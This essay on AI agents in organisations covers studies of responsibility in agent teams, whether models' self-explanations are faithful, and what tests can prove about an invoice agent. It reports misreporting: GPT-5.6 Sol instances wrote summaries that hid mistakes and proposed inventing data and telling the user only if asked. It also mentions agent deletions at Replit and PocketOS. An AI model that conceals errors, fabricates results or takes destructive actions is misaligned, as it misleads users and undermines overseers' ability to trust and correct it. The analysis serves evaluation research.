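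Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it if they discovered this. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The evidence was weaker for the news task. The evidence also depends on another Claude model, which read the transcripts and labelled the behaviours after learning how each program had performed.

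The researchers then tried to fix the teams. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, worked better. On the sepsis task, this was effective with three of the five models and had mixed results with the other two. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements. In a separate test with Opus 4.1, a similar "ethics lead" improved teams that wrote consulting proposals.

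This is strong evidence that a role is more than a name. All the coders could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the lead apparently needed no new permissions. A few sentences in a prompt changed what the agent checked and repaired. But those sentences described duties, and a title alone might have had much less effect. Telling *every* coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The important factor seems to be that one particular agent has the job of checking the whole system.

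The result also shows that the tests can conflict. An agent that rewrites a colleague's part of the program is doing what Srinivasan and colleagues wanted, but Zhang and colleagues could count the same action as overstepping. Agents in the sepsis teams often stayed within their assigned part of the work, which is normally what a user would want. Whether either behaviour shows good judgement depends on who has which duty. A company that splits its invoice work among several agents should therefore explicitly assign one of them to check the whole payment.

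A program that treated all 100 patients would get a perfect safety score, so a higher score means more caution but not necessarily better decisions. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

The duty made the lead no more accountable than the other coders, since it still had nothing to lose if a patient died, but it did improve the work. A company can therefore benefit from assigning a duty clearly without believing that an agent can be held accountable for the result.

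### Whether an agent can report its own reasons

For someone who has to explain why an agent made a bad payment, the easiest approach is to ask the agent. The agents' written confessions after the Replit and PocketOS deletions showed how persuasive such answers can be. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable.

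Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test it indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary by task and model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs and that the existing tests don't suit explanations of this kind.

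The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from prediction experiments. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes experiments in which one model tries to predict another's behaviour, with and without the other's explanation. The explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions and left the rest wrong. These gains count against dismissing everything an agent writes about itself as noise.

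Predicting what an agent will do is also slightly different from explaining what it did. If the invoice agent writes that it trusts any email from a supplier's usual address, its owner may be able to predict how it will treat the next forged email. She can test that prediction, but she still won't know whether this was why the agent paid in response to the last one.

Models' reports about their own condition do not seem very reliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change of wording can alter what a model writes about its state, such as whether it is uncertain, even when the state stays the same. Investigators should be especially careful with leading questions, since "Why did you panic?" may produce an account of panic.

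An explanation can also leave things out. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances wrote instructions in their working summaries to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. One instance that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are low, but an owner who relies on the agent's own report to find its mistakes would miss the cases she most needs to see.

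### What a test can settle

Sending the invoice agent forged invoices would measure its risk judgement quite directly, as long as the testers also counted how many genuine ones it held up. If an agent passes all *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent that stops all 300 forgeries could therefore miss about 1 in 100. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the company would need it to stop about 3,000 forgeries without a mistake, and would have to repeat the test when the provider changes the model. The test also wouldn't cover tricks that fraudsters think of and the testers didn't.

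Expertise can be measured in much the same way, task by task. A professional identity can only partly be measured. A test can establish whether the agent phones the supplier as often as a good accounts clerk does, but a professional identity also includes things a test can't provide, such as a licence that somebody could take away.

Accountability doesn't depend on how well an agent performs. A test could check whether an agent gives the same reasons a month later and sticks to them, which is one condition for accountability. But even an agent that passed this test and stopped every forged invoice would have nothing to lose if it paid the next one. At most, its record would help its owner defend the decision to trust it.

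The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic, which they held responsible without needing a benchmark. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to knowingly give false reports to the police, but Geo News points out that the law specifies "a person".
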